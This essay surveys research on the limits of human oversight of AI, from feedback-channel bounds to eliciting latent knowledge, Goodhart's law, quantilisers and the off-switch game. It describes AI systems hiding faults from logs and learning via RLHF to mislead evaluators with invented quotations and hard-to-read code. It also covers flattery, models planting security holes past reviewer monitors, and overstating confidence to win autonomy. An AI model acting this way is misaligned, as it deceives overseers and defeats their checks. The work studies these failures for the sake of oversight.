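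In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, possibly with errors. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a channel with two stages. The overseer's aim leads to a judgement, and that judgement leads to a signal the reasoner receives. Either stage can lose information. The official may want to keep an old orchard but fail to notice that a design destroys it. Or she may notice but be able to respond only with "approve" or "reject".

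A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Picking out one of M equally likely aims takes log₂ M bits, so picking out one of 1,024 takes 10. The mutual information between an aim and a signal is the average number of bits by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the aim. The capacity of a stage is the most mutual information it allows. A signal cannot contain more information about the aim than the judgement behind it, so the whole channel can convey no more than the smaller of the two stages' capacities. If the official can sort designs into eight equally common classes, her judgement carries up to 3 bits, but one press of a button conveys at most 1.

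A comparison usually conveys less than a full bit because people make mistakes. Suppose the official compares two designs, and a reliable answer would rule out half of her possible aims. If she picks the wrong design 32 per cent of the time, her answer conveys about 0.1 bit.

Now suppose she has one of 1,024 equally likely aims and makes 50 such comparisons. Together they convey at most 5 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result named after Robert Fano, gives the smallest possible chance that the reasoner picks the wrong aim. With I for the information conveyed,

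$$P(\text{wrong})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 M}\ =\ 1-\frac{5+1}{10}\ =\ 40\%.$$

The argument is short:

1. The reasoner needed 10 bits and received at most 5, so at least 5 bits of uncertainty remain.
2. Imagine that somebody tells the reasoner whether its best guess is right. That answer is worth at most 1 bit.
3. If the guess is right, no uncertainty is left. If it is wrong, at most 10 bits are left.
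4. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + 10 × P(wrong). Since it is at least 5, P(wrong) is at least 0.4.

The reasoner cannot beat this bound, however intelligent it is, and its actual error rate can be much higher. If the 5 bits came as five perfectly reliable answers, each halving the list, 32 aims would remain and a guess among them would be wrong 97 per cent of the time. With 90 comparisons the bound falls to zero, but the reasoner could still choose the wrong aim.

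### A floor and a ceiling

Cao turns Fano's inequality into a bound on loss, where 0 is a perfect action and 1 is the worst possible. The proof uses a list of M aims, each with one action that suits it. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and an action meant for another aim has a loss of at least ε + Δ. With C for the capacity of the channel in bits, the average loss is at least

$$(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right),$$

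or zero if that expression is negative. If we treat the 50 comparisons as one signal and set ε to 0.1 and Δ to 0.5, the loss is at least 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot bring the loss below this floor. That is true if every signal concerns a newly drawn aim, as the theorem assumes. If an official has one lasting aim, however, information about it accumulates across her comparisons. Her 50 comparisons carried up to 5 bits, and 500 could carry up to 50, so she is limited by how many comparisons she has time to make.

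The ceiling comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained system does on new cases than on its training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true loss}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where m is the number of labels. The losses are averages over P, the range of systems that training might produce, and KL measures how far P has moved from a starting range Q, chosen before anyone saw the data. Cao shows that the expected value of KL is at most mC plus some further terms. One of these covers what the context already reveals about the aim, and another covers what the system learns about quirks of the particular sample.

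The same capacity therefore appears in both bounds, but the ceiling on the gap between training loss and true loss is often too high to be useful. Dividing mC by 2m leaves C/2, which does not shrink as labels accumulate. If KL is as large as Cao's limit allows, the ceiling is 0.19 at 0.1 bit per label and exceeds 1, the maximum possible loss, above about 2.9 bits per label.

The bounds also depend on strong assumptions. Every possible action must be poor for all but one of the listed aims, the cases must be independent, and the overseer's judgement of one case must not affect the next. The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if the training cases come from the same artificial mixture of aims as the floor, and if the measured loss matches the true loss on average. The official's situation fits this loosely at best. Many embankments would suit several of her aims fairly well, and a tired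 reviewer judges the fortieth drawing differently from the first.

### When a repair and a concealed fault look alike

Capacity measures how much a signal conveys, but an overseer can send many bits that contain no information about what matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. The paper drops the usual assumption that people see everything relevant. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and can stop error messages from reaching the user's log.

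Similarly, suppose a fault in the flood gate's software produces error messages, and the official sees only the log. The reasoner can try to repair the fault, which works 60 per cent of the time, or switch off the messages. The official values a working gate at 10 and a visible fault at 0, because staff can close the gate by hand. She values a hidden fault at −10, because nobody will know to close it.

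| What happens | What the official sees | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The repair works | Clean log | 10 |
| The repair fails | Error messages | 0 |
| The reasoner hides the fault | Clean log | −10 |

Trying the repair is worth 6 on average, and hiding the fault is worth −10. But the official has to rate a clean log without knowing what produced it. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a clean log conceals a fault, she rates it 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Training on her ratings then teaches the reasoner to hide the fault, which earns 8 every time, rather than try the repair, which earns 8 only when it works, or 4.8 on average.

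Making the overseer more suspicious does not solve the problem. If she puts the chance of concealment at 60 per cent, she rates a clean log at −2, so the reasoner does better by leaving the fault visible than by repairing it. Suppose the reasoner could also prove that a repair had worked by running a test programme that reduces the value of the outcome by 7. A proven repair would be worth 3, and attempting one would yield 1.8 on average. Training would now favour attempting a proven repair, although a repair without the test programme is worth 6.

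In the first kind of behaviour, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the system gets a better rating by making the overseer overestimate it more. In the second, which they call overjustification, the system makes her underestimate it less, but doing so worsens its real results. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy that training on such feedback prefers to an optimal one shows at least one of these faults.

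A developer who knows what the official believes about things she cannot see may still be unable to infer what she wants from her ratings. Suppose she values a repaired gate at 10 and a hidden fault at −10, and the developer knows that she always gives concealment a 25 per cent chance. She rates a clean log at 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. Another official with the same belief might value a repaired gate at 0 and a hidden fault at 20, and would also rate a clean log at 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 20 = 5. The first official wants faults repaired and the second wants them hidden, but the developer could not tell them apart from their ratings, even after infinitely many comparisons.

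Lang and colleagues describe exactly what the overseer's feedback leaves unknown. Let **B** be the table of her beliefs about what happened, given each thing she might see, and let G be the true value of each course of events. Her feedback depends only on **B**G, so adding any G′ with **B**G′ = 0 leaves it unchanged. The two officials' values differ by −10 on a repaired gate and +30 on a hidden fault. Weighted by the probabilities they assign to each, these differences cancel, since 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0, so both officials give the same feedback.

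In some cases there is no such ambiguity, and correcting for the overseer's blind spots works. In four small simulations, a learner told what its simulated human could see found the best policy in three, while standard training found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck and the failure to ambiguity. With real people, the developer would first have to find out what they believe about everything they cannot see. It would be simpler for the official to test the gate by hand now and then. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest mixing a few full observations, which are harder to get, with many easier partial ones.

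### When the overseer has the facts but cannot work them out

A gate test supplies missing information but not missing computation. The digits of RSA-896 determine its two prime factors, so by Fano's measure someone who has the number is missing no information about the factors. They are still very hard to compute.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) applies this idea to safety filters, programs that read a model's output and block what is harmful. A filter usually has to decide quickly, so it does far less computation than the model. Cryptographers can construct cases in which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, although a generator that holds a secret key can. Training also tends to make harmful outputs rarer but not impossible. An output with a probability of one in a million would still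 appear about a thousand times in a billion answers.

In the experiments, the measured rate of harmful outputs fell as filters received more computation, but it levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weaker evidence than the cryptographic argument. The filters and the measure of harm relied heavily on keywords, so crude methods may explain the plateau, rather than a shortage of computation. The cryptographic cases are also deliberately constructed, and ordinary flood reports may be much easier to judge.

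Instead of filtering a single answer, the official could question the reasoner until they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates what this would require. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives. Each objective depends on which of D possible states the world is in, and each agent starts with its own probabilities for those states and its own private information. The agents announce what they expect and revise their expectations after hearing from the others. They finish when every pair of agents differs by at most ε on the expected value of each objective, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

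Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that if all the agents start with the same probabilities, the number of messages they need does not depend on D, as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) explains. Without shared starting probabilities, Nayebi's method first has to construct them, which can take a number of messages proportional to N²D for each objective. With thirty yes-or-no facts about the clay, the storms and the gate, D is over a billion.

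Nayebi also proves a lower bound for any method. In the worst case, the number of bits the agents exchange must grow at least in proportion to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. That is manageable for one official with ten aims, but not if she wants a separate objective for every possible state of the river. Nayebi shows that, for one natural class of methods, communication must also grow with D when the agents' starting probabilities differ.

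These bounds apply even to agents with unlimited computing power. Agents with limited power have to estimate each other's expectations by sampling, and the number of steps in Nayebi's method then grows exponentially. Even for two agents who share starting probabilities and have one objective and very loose standards of agreement, the upper limit on steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. That limit is for one method, so a better method might need far fewer steps.

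A separate lower bound concerns rare events. If two agents learn by sampling and disagree only about a one-in-a-million event, they need about a million samples to find the disagreement. Such a rare difference hardly changes an average, so the bound matters mainly to an overseer who cares about the rare event itself, as the official cares about a storm larger than any on record.

Nayebi recommends choosing a few objectives and concentrating checks where mistakes would be most dangerous. The advice seems sound, although the lower bounds describe worst cases and the official does not need to agree with the reasoner about everything to approve an embankment. The assumption that each party announces what it really expects is more doubtful, because the official has no obvious way to ensure that the reasoner does.

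### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the reasoner knows whether the gate still has a fault, the official could ask it, but may not be able to check the answer. Getting a system to report what it knows, including things its overseer cannot check, is a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved in 2024.

Suppose a developer trains the reasoner to answer questions about the gate. Training could produce an honest reporter, which gives the answer its own information supports, or a human simulator, which predicts what the official would believe from what she can see and gives that as its answer. The developer trains on questions whose answers the official can check, such as whether the gate closed during yesterday's test. Her beliefs about these questions are correct, so both systems give the same answers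 and receive the same reward.

The two systems differ only on questions she cannot check. If a clean log hides a fault, the honest reporter says there is a fault, while the simulator says there is none because that is what she would believe. Any training rule that depends only on the answers to checkable questions must treat the two systems alike. Asking more checkable questions provides many bits of information about the gate but none about which system the developer has built.

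Mistakes in the official's checking make this worse. If she labels 1,000 answers and gets 30 wrong, the reward favours the simulator, because it reproduces her mistakes while the honest reporter disagrees with them. She could pay experts to check harder questions, and their answers might expose a system that simulates her beliefs. But a system that simulates what she would believe with the experts' help would pass that test and still fail on questions the experts cannot settle.

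Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a similar problem with AI agents whose supervisors only approve or reject their work. An agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". Lumbroso proposes that agents state, for every important choice, what would have made them choose differently. The reasoner might state that it would have recommended the low embankment if the borings had shown sand instead of clay. Someone could then change the borings in the input and see whether the recommendation changes. This tests whether a stated reason predicts what the reasoner does, but Lumbroso does not claim that it recovers what the reasoner computed.

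### Pointing to what the reasoner already knows

The strongest reply to these limits is that the official's signals only have to point to something the reasoner already knows. Fifty weak comparisons left at least a 40 per cent chance of error among 1,024 aims. If the reasoner's earlier training has correctly ruled out all but eight of them, picking one takes 3 bits, and Fano's inequality no longer implies a minimum chance of error. The reasoner still needed the other 7 bits, but it may have got them from text that people wrote for other purposes rather than from the official.

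If a capable system learns the truth more readily than it learns a labeller's mistakes, a developer might not need labels that distinguish a system that reports honestly from one that predicts what a human would say. The best evidence for this is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small AI model play the part of the human overseer. Each experiment had three steps:

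1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap the student recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{large model with correct answers}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

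Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and a large model trained with perfect supervision gets 90 per cent. If the same model trained by the weak supervisor gets 75 per cent, it has recovered half the gap. If it only copied its supervisor, it would get 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models when a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, the stronger model recovered more than 40 per cent of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real oversight, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

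Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped on chess, but no method worked on every task.

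The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

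Later theory explains how a student can outdo the labels it learns from. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) found that the student's gain over its supervisor is roughly equal to the misfit, which is how much the two still disagree after training. For example, suppose the truth is at (0, 0), the supervisor's answer is at (3, 4), and the student can only represent points on the horizontal axis. The student learns the point on that axis nearest to the supervisor's answer, which is (3, 0). Because it cannot reproduce the vertical part of the supervisor's mistake, its squared error is 9, while the supervisor's is 9 + 16 = 25. The gain is the difference, 16, which is also the misfit, measured as the squared distance between their answers.

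This picture depends on the student being able to represent the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extended the result by dropping some of the earlier assumptions about what the student can represent. Its analysis also suggests that students gain from making more confident predictions, which fits the 2023 results. In the paper's experiments, making the training objective less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty consistently helped the student.

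Under some conditions, a student can perform much better than the weaker teacher that trained it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple networks in which the student is stronger because it is wider. For one family of targets, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

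*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a pattern close to the one Burns and colleagues saw. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the benefit. When data are scarce, fitting the labels closely is harmless or harmful depending on how much data there is. A developer therefore cannot assume that more labels or longer training will make a student more accurate.

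These explanations also weaken the case that a student's success reveals hidden knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. Because the student sees only a limited number of labelled examples, it cannot copy the teacher exactly, and this alone can give it an advantage. A student might therefore beat its supervisor by smoothing out random errors, without knowing anything the supervisor did not. The official needs more than fewer random errors, because she wants the reasoner to report what it has worked out about the clay.

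Burns and colleagues noted two reasons their experiments may be easier than overseeing a system more capable than people. Their large models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. No such text exists for abilities that no person has. Little in the large models' training would have taught them how a small model makes mistakes, whereas a future reasoner will probably have learned a great deal about how people make them. In early tests, the large models improved more on the small model supervising them when its errors were hard to imitate. An official's errors may be easy to imitate for a reasoner trained on decades of planning reports and public inquiries, which describe many officials who trusted a clean log.

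## What happens when the overseer's judgement becomes the target

When the official compares three or four designs, her mistakes may favour any of them. When a reasoner searches thousands of designs for the one she will rate highest, it will probably find one that she overrates. This can happen without the reasoner intending it or knowing anything about her mistakes, because overrating a design makes it more likely to get the highest rating.

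### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the reasoner draws up 1,000 plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The official estimates each value with an independent error from the same distribution, so her estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the best-looking plan appears to be worth about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6. Half of the variance in her estimates comes from error, so on average a plan is worth half its estimate, which is about 2.3 for the best-looking plan.

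James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the optimiser's curse in 2006. Searching still helps, because with a million plans the winner would look worth about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4, while a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average.

If the official knows the variance s² of her error on each plan, she can correct for it by dividing that plan's estimate by 1 + s². This leaves the ranking unchanged if she is equally unsure about every plan, but otherwise it can change her choice. Suppose an unusual plan looks worth 4 with an error variance of 3, and a conventional one looks worth 3 with an error variance of 0.5. The corrected values are 1 and 2, so she should pick the conventional plan.

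Searching gains almost nothing if huge errors are common enough. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its extreme values are far more frequent. If the official's errors followed it, then more than half the time the best-looking of 1,000 plans would appear to be worth over 400, while its average true value would be less than 0.01. An estimate that high almost always comes from an enormous error, which is about as likely to fall on a poor plan as on a good one. Flood models may well have errors like this, because one wrong assumption about the clay can make a weak embankment look safe by a wide margin.

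### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of it. In the regressional form, also called the optimiser's curse, someone who selects the embankment with the best simulated result also selects for errors in the simulation.

The extremal form occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure was reliable. Among embankments up to four metres high, the higher ones may have kept their districts drier. A reasoner that maximises height might propose a twelve-metre embankment, whose weight would squeeze out the wet clay beneath it.

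In the causal form, the measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Suppose districts with many inspection reports rarely flood, because wealthy districts can pay for both inspections and repairs. If the reasoner orders more reports, the official's figures will improve but the embankment will be no stronger.

The adversarial form requires another agent with its own aims. If a reasoner prefers a particular design and knows which twelve storms the official will test, it can adjust the design to survive those twelve and neglect the others.

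Correcting for average error helps only with the regressional form. The official could guard against the extremal form by staying close to designs engineers have built before, and against the adversarial form by choosing her test storms at random after the design is final. She could guard against the causal form only if she knew why the measure had previously tracked the goal.

### Training on approval

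Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), discussed in the previous section, makes human ratings a target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a system more convincing without making it more accurate. The study used two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

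One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For each task, people judged the model's outputs from before and after training on 250 questions. The 35 evaluators who judged the story answers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements.

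The reward during training was automated. For the stories, it came from a second model that predicted human judgements, trained either on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question or on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
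|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being lazy. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program failed at least one of the evaluators' tests but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

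Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later checked the code behind these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the reward saw no story at all. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but not reliably reward correct ones.

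Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences on stories, using a newer model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, but had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, in which the software had cut off roughly a third of the prompts. The original researchers defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often lack it too.

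The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where the system can usually find the right answer and the reward is partly tied to it. It is better evidence about what happens when ratings barely depend on the truth. The official's ratings of claims about the clay are close to that case.

Evidence from newer systems supports the worry, though it measures different things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On a benchmark about selling products, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering to be reliable. *The Behavioral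 Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study of 3,075 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which most users came to prefer a flattering AI because it made them feel understood, not because it gave better advice.

Users who rate a conversation they enjoyed give different feedback from evaluators paid to find errors. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' ratings has misled people in practice, but doubt that we can infer much from the 2024 experiment about training on paid evaluators' judgements. The official is somewhere between the two groups, because she wants a sound embankment but would also like a report that lets her finish by Friday.

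### Quantilisers

A developer can limit the damage by making the system optimise less. Jessica Taylor proposed a system called a quantiliser that does this. It starts from a base behaviour that people consider reasonably safe, such as the range of designs that human engineers would propose. It ranks those designs by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with the same relative odds as in the base behaviour. It imitates the engineers when q is 1 and becomes an ordinary optimiser as q approaches 0.

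On average, the quantiliser does at most 1/q times as much harm as the base behaviour, even if nobody can say which designs are harmful. Let B(a) be the probability of design a under the base behaviour, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) any non-negative measure of its harm.

1. The designs that the quantiliser keeps have a total probability of q under the base behaviour. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each of them by q.
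2. It gives every other design a probability of 0, so Q(a) is never more than B(a)/q.
3. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all designs gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a B(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose one in a million of the engineers' designs would send floodwater into the hospital in a way the official could not detect. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks such a design with a probability of at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. If the official's estimates overrate these designs so much that all of them are in the top 1 per cent, an ordinary optimiser might pick one every time, but the quantiliser's limit still holds.

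The drawback is a less valuable plan. In the example with 1,000 plans and normal errors, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten best-looking plans, which are worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the single best-looking one. The loss is greater when the reasoner is useful for finding ideas that people would not. If engineers would propose a brilliant design one time in a billion, the quantiliser will pick it at most one time in ten million.

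The bound also applies to only one decision at a time. If each decision carries a one in 10,000 risk of a faulty choice, the chance of at least one over 1,000 independent decisions is nearly 10 per cent. The bound also depends on how often the base behaviour produces faults. If one in a thousand of the engineers' designs had the hidden fault, the same quantiliser could pick a faulty one 10 per cent of the time.

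### Adjusting caution to results

The developer of a quantiliser has to choose q in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting an agent's caution as the results come in. The agent gives each possible action a a utility U(a). Several weaker overseers also score each action, along with a safe baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. The method then selects the action with the highest value of

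$$U(a)-\lambda\sum_i\big|s_i(a)-s_i(a_0)\big|,$$

where sᵢ is the score from overseer i, and λ sets how much weight their concerns receive. After each action, somebody observes a loss ℓ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (a full violation), and the method changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the acceptable rate of violations and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a violation and falls by 0.015 after a harmless action, so one violation cancels out 19 harmless actions.

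This rule keeps the long-run rate of violations at or below α, even if the situations are chosen to defeat it:

1. Adding up all the changes to λ over T actions shows that the average loss equals α plus (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT).
2. Once λ is high enough, the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the agent takes the baseline action. By assumption this causes no loss, so λ falls again and can never rise far above that level.
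3. The difference between the final and initial λ therefore has an upper limit, and dividing it by a growing T makes its effect disappear.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software faults. For each one, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough repair. In half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security hole in the thorough repair. Ten reviewers, all copies of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the repairs after seeing four random files from the project.

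Always using the thorough repair solved 29.0 per cent of the problems but let in a planted hole 55.0 per cent of the time. Always using the minimal repair let in no planted holes but solved only 12.0 per cent of the problems. With a target of 5 per cent, the method let in a planted hole 5.0 per cent of the time and solved 14.3 per cent of the problems, so it gave up most of what the more thorough repairs could have gained.

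The reviewers seem to have contributed little to this. Choosing the thorough repair at random 9 per cent of the time, and the minimal one otherwise, would also have let in a hole about 5 per cent of the time and solved about 13.5 per cent of the problems. This may be partly because the penalty counts any difference from the baseline, so it applies equally to repairs the reviewers consider much better and those they consider much worse.

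In a text-based adventure game, caution reduced the reward less. A target of 15 per cent cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. A target of 5 per cent cut violations to 6.2 per cent, but the reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5.

The larger difficulty for a limited overseer is observing the loss. The researchers knew which repairs contained a hole because they had asked for the holes. If an official noticed only half of the violations, the method would hold the rate of noticed violations at 5 per cent, while the true rate could be 10 per cent. Overman and Bayati also warn that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It could adjust the gate's closing rule after each false alarm, but an adjustment made after an embankment failed would come too late to prevent the damage.

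### Letting the reasoner ask

Another way to limit optimisation is for the reasoner to ask the overseer before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed this choice as the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The main result, as Overman and Bayati (2025) summarise it in *The Oversight Game*, is that the robot lets the human intervene only if it is unsure what it should want and treats her decision as evidence of what that is.

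Suppose the reasoner considers emptying an upstream reservoir before a storm. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this does the official 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance that it does her 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she can always tell which case it is, asking her is worth 6, because she permits the release only when it helps. If she judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 40 per cent.

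Now suppose the reasoner is 95 per cent sure that the release will help. Acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should ask only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A reasoner that serves her interests therefore has less reason to ask as it comes to know more than she does. If she is wrong 20 per cent of the time and insists on being asked, the average value falls from 9 to 7.5. She may reasonably accept that loss if she doubts that the reasoner's 95 per cent is correct.

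*The Oversight Game* extends this single choice to a long series. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can correct an action only if the AI asks and she oversees. The main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the human does not lose. One condition is that whenever either party changes its own behaviour, its gain or loss matches the change in a single shared quantity. Another is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The AI's gain then means that the shared quantity has risen, so the human's result cannot have fallen.

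The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both parties the same reward, but that makes the theorem hardly surprising. It matters more whether the reward is right. In one experiment, the reward fell by 50 for an unsafe action and by 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, asking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent. To set such a reward, somebody has to specify in advance which actions count as unsafe.

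In that experiment, an agent moved through a grid along a route it had learned before the researchers added lava. The simulated human could recognise danger but not the best way round it, so she corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Training reduced violations from about 15 per cent to zero, with the two parties intervening on about 28 per cent of steps. In a second experiment, two language models played the AI and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI asked the human at 99.4 per cent of the risky points and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. Overman and Bayati say tests with real people are still to come.

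They also bound the loss in performance. If each correction costs at most ε compared with the agent's usual behaviour, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, the total loss is at most

$$\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the loss could reach 10, which is the full reward for reaching the goal in the grid. The guarantee is useful only if the human's corrections are nearly as good as what the agent would have done, or if she rarely has to make them.

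### When autonomy depends on the reasoner's own report

An official who cannot tell which decisions are risky could ask the reasoner how confident it is, and let it act alone when its confidence is high enough. Lovén and colleagues show that this goes wrong if the reasoner also gains from acting alone. They score its reports with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. If the true chance of success is p, reporting r instead adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty, so reporting p is best when nothing else depends on the report.

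Suppose the official requires a reported confidence of 90 per cent. A reasoner with a true chance of 70 per cent incurs a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 for overstating it by 20 points. If acting alone is worth more than 0.04 to the reasoner, it should report exactly 90 per cent. If acting alone is worth 0.1, the reasoner gains by overstating any true chance above about 58 per cent, because the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32.

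The official can sometimes allow for this by raising the requirement. If acting alone is worth 0.0025 to the reasoner, it will overstate its confidence by at most 5 points, so she can require a stated confidence of 95 per cent to ensure a true chance of at least 90 per cent. If acting alone is worth 0.1, she would have to require more than 100 per cent for the same guarantee. The number of outcomes needed to detect overstatement from the reasoner's record is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the overstatement, so an overstatement of 2 points takes about a hundred times as many outcomes to detect as one of 20 points.

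The credibility trilemma states that if some of the most useful actions fall below the required confidence, a reasoner cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence exactly and act without approval. This follows almost immediately, because an honest report would stop those actions. The reasoner can achieve any two of the three, but if it gives up usefulness, it needs a safe enough alternative.

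Lovén and colleagues tested the pressure to overstate by generating 32 answers to each of 100 questions with a small language model and selecting the answer with the highest combined score for acting alone and accurate confidence. When acting alone carried four times the weight of accurate confidence, the Brier penalty was 41.2 per cent higher than when it carried none. The penalty also rose with two other small models. The experiment selected among existing answers and did not train any model, so it tests the scoring rule more than the behaviour of a trained system.

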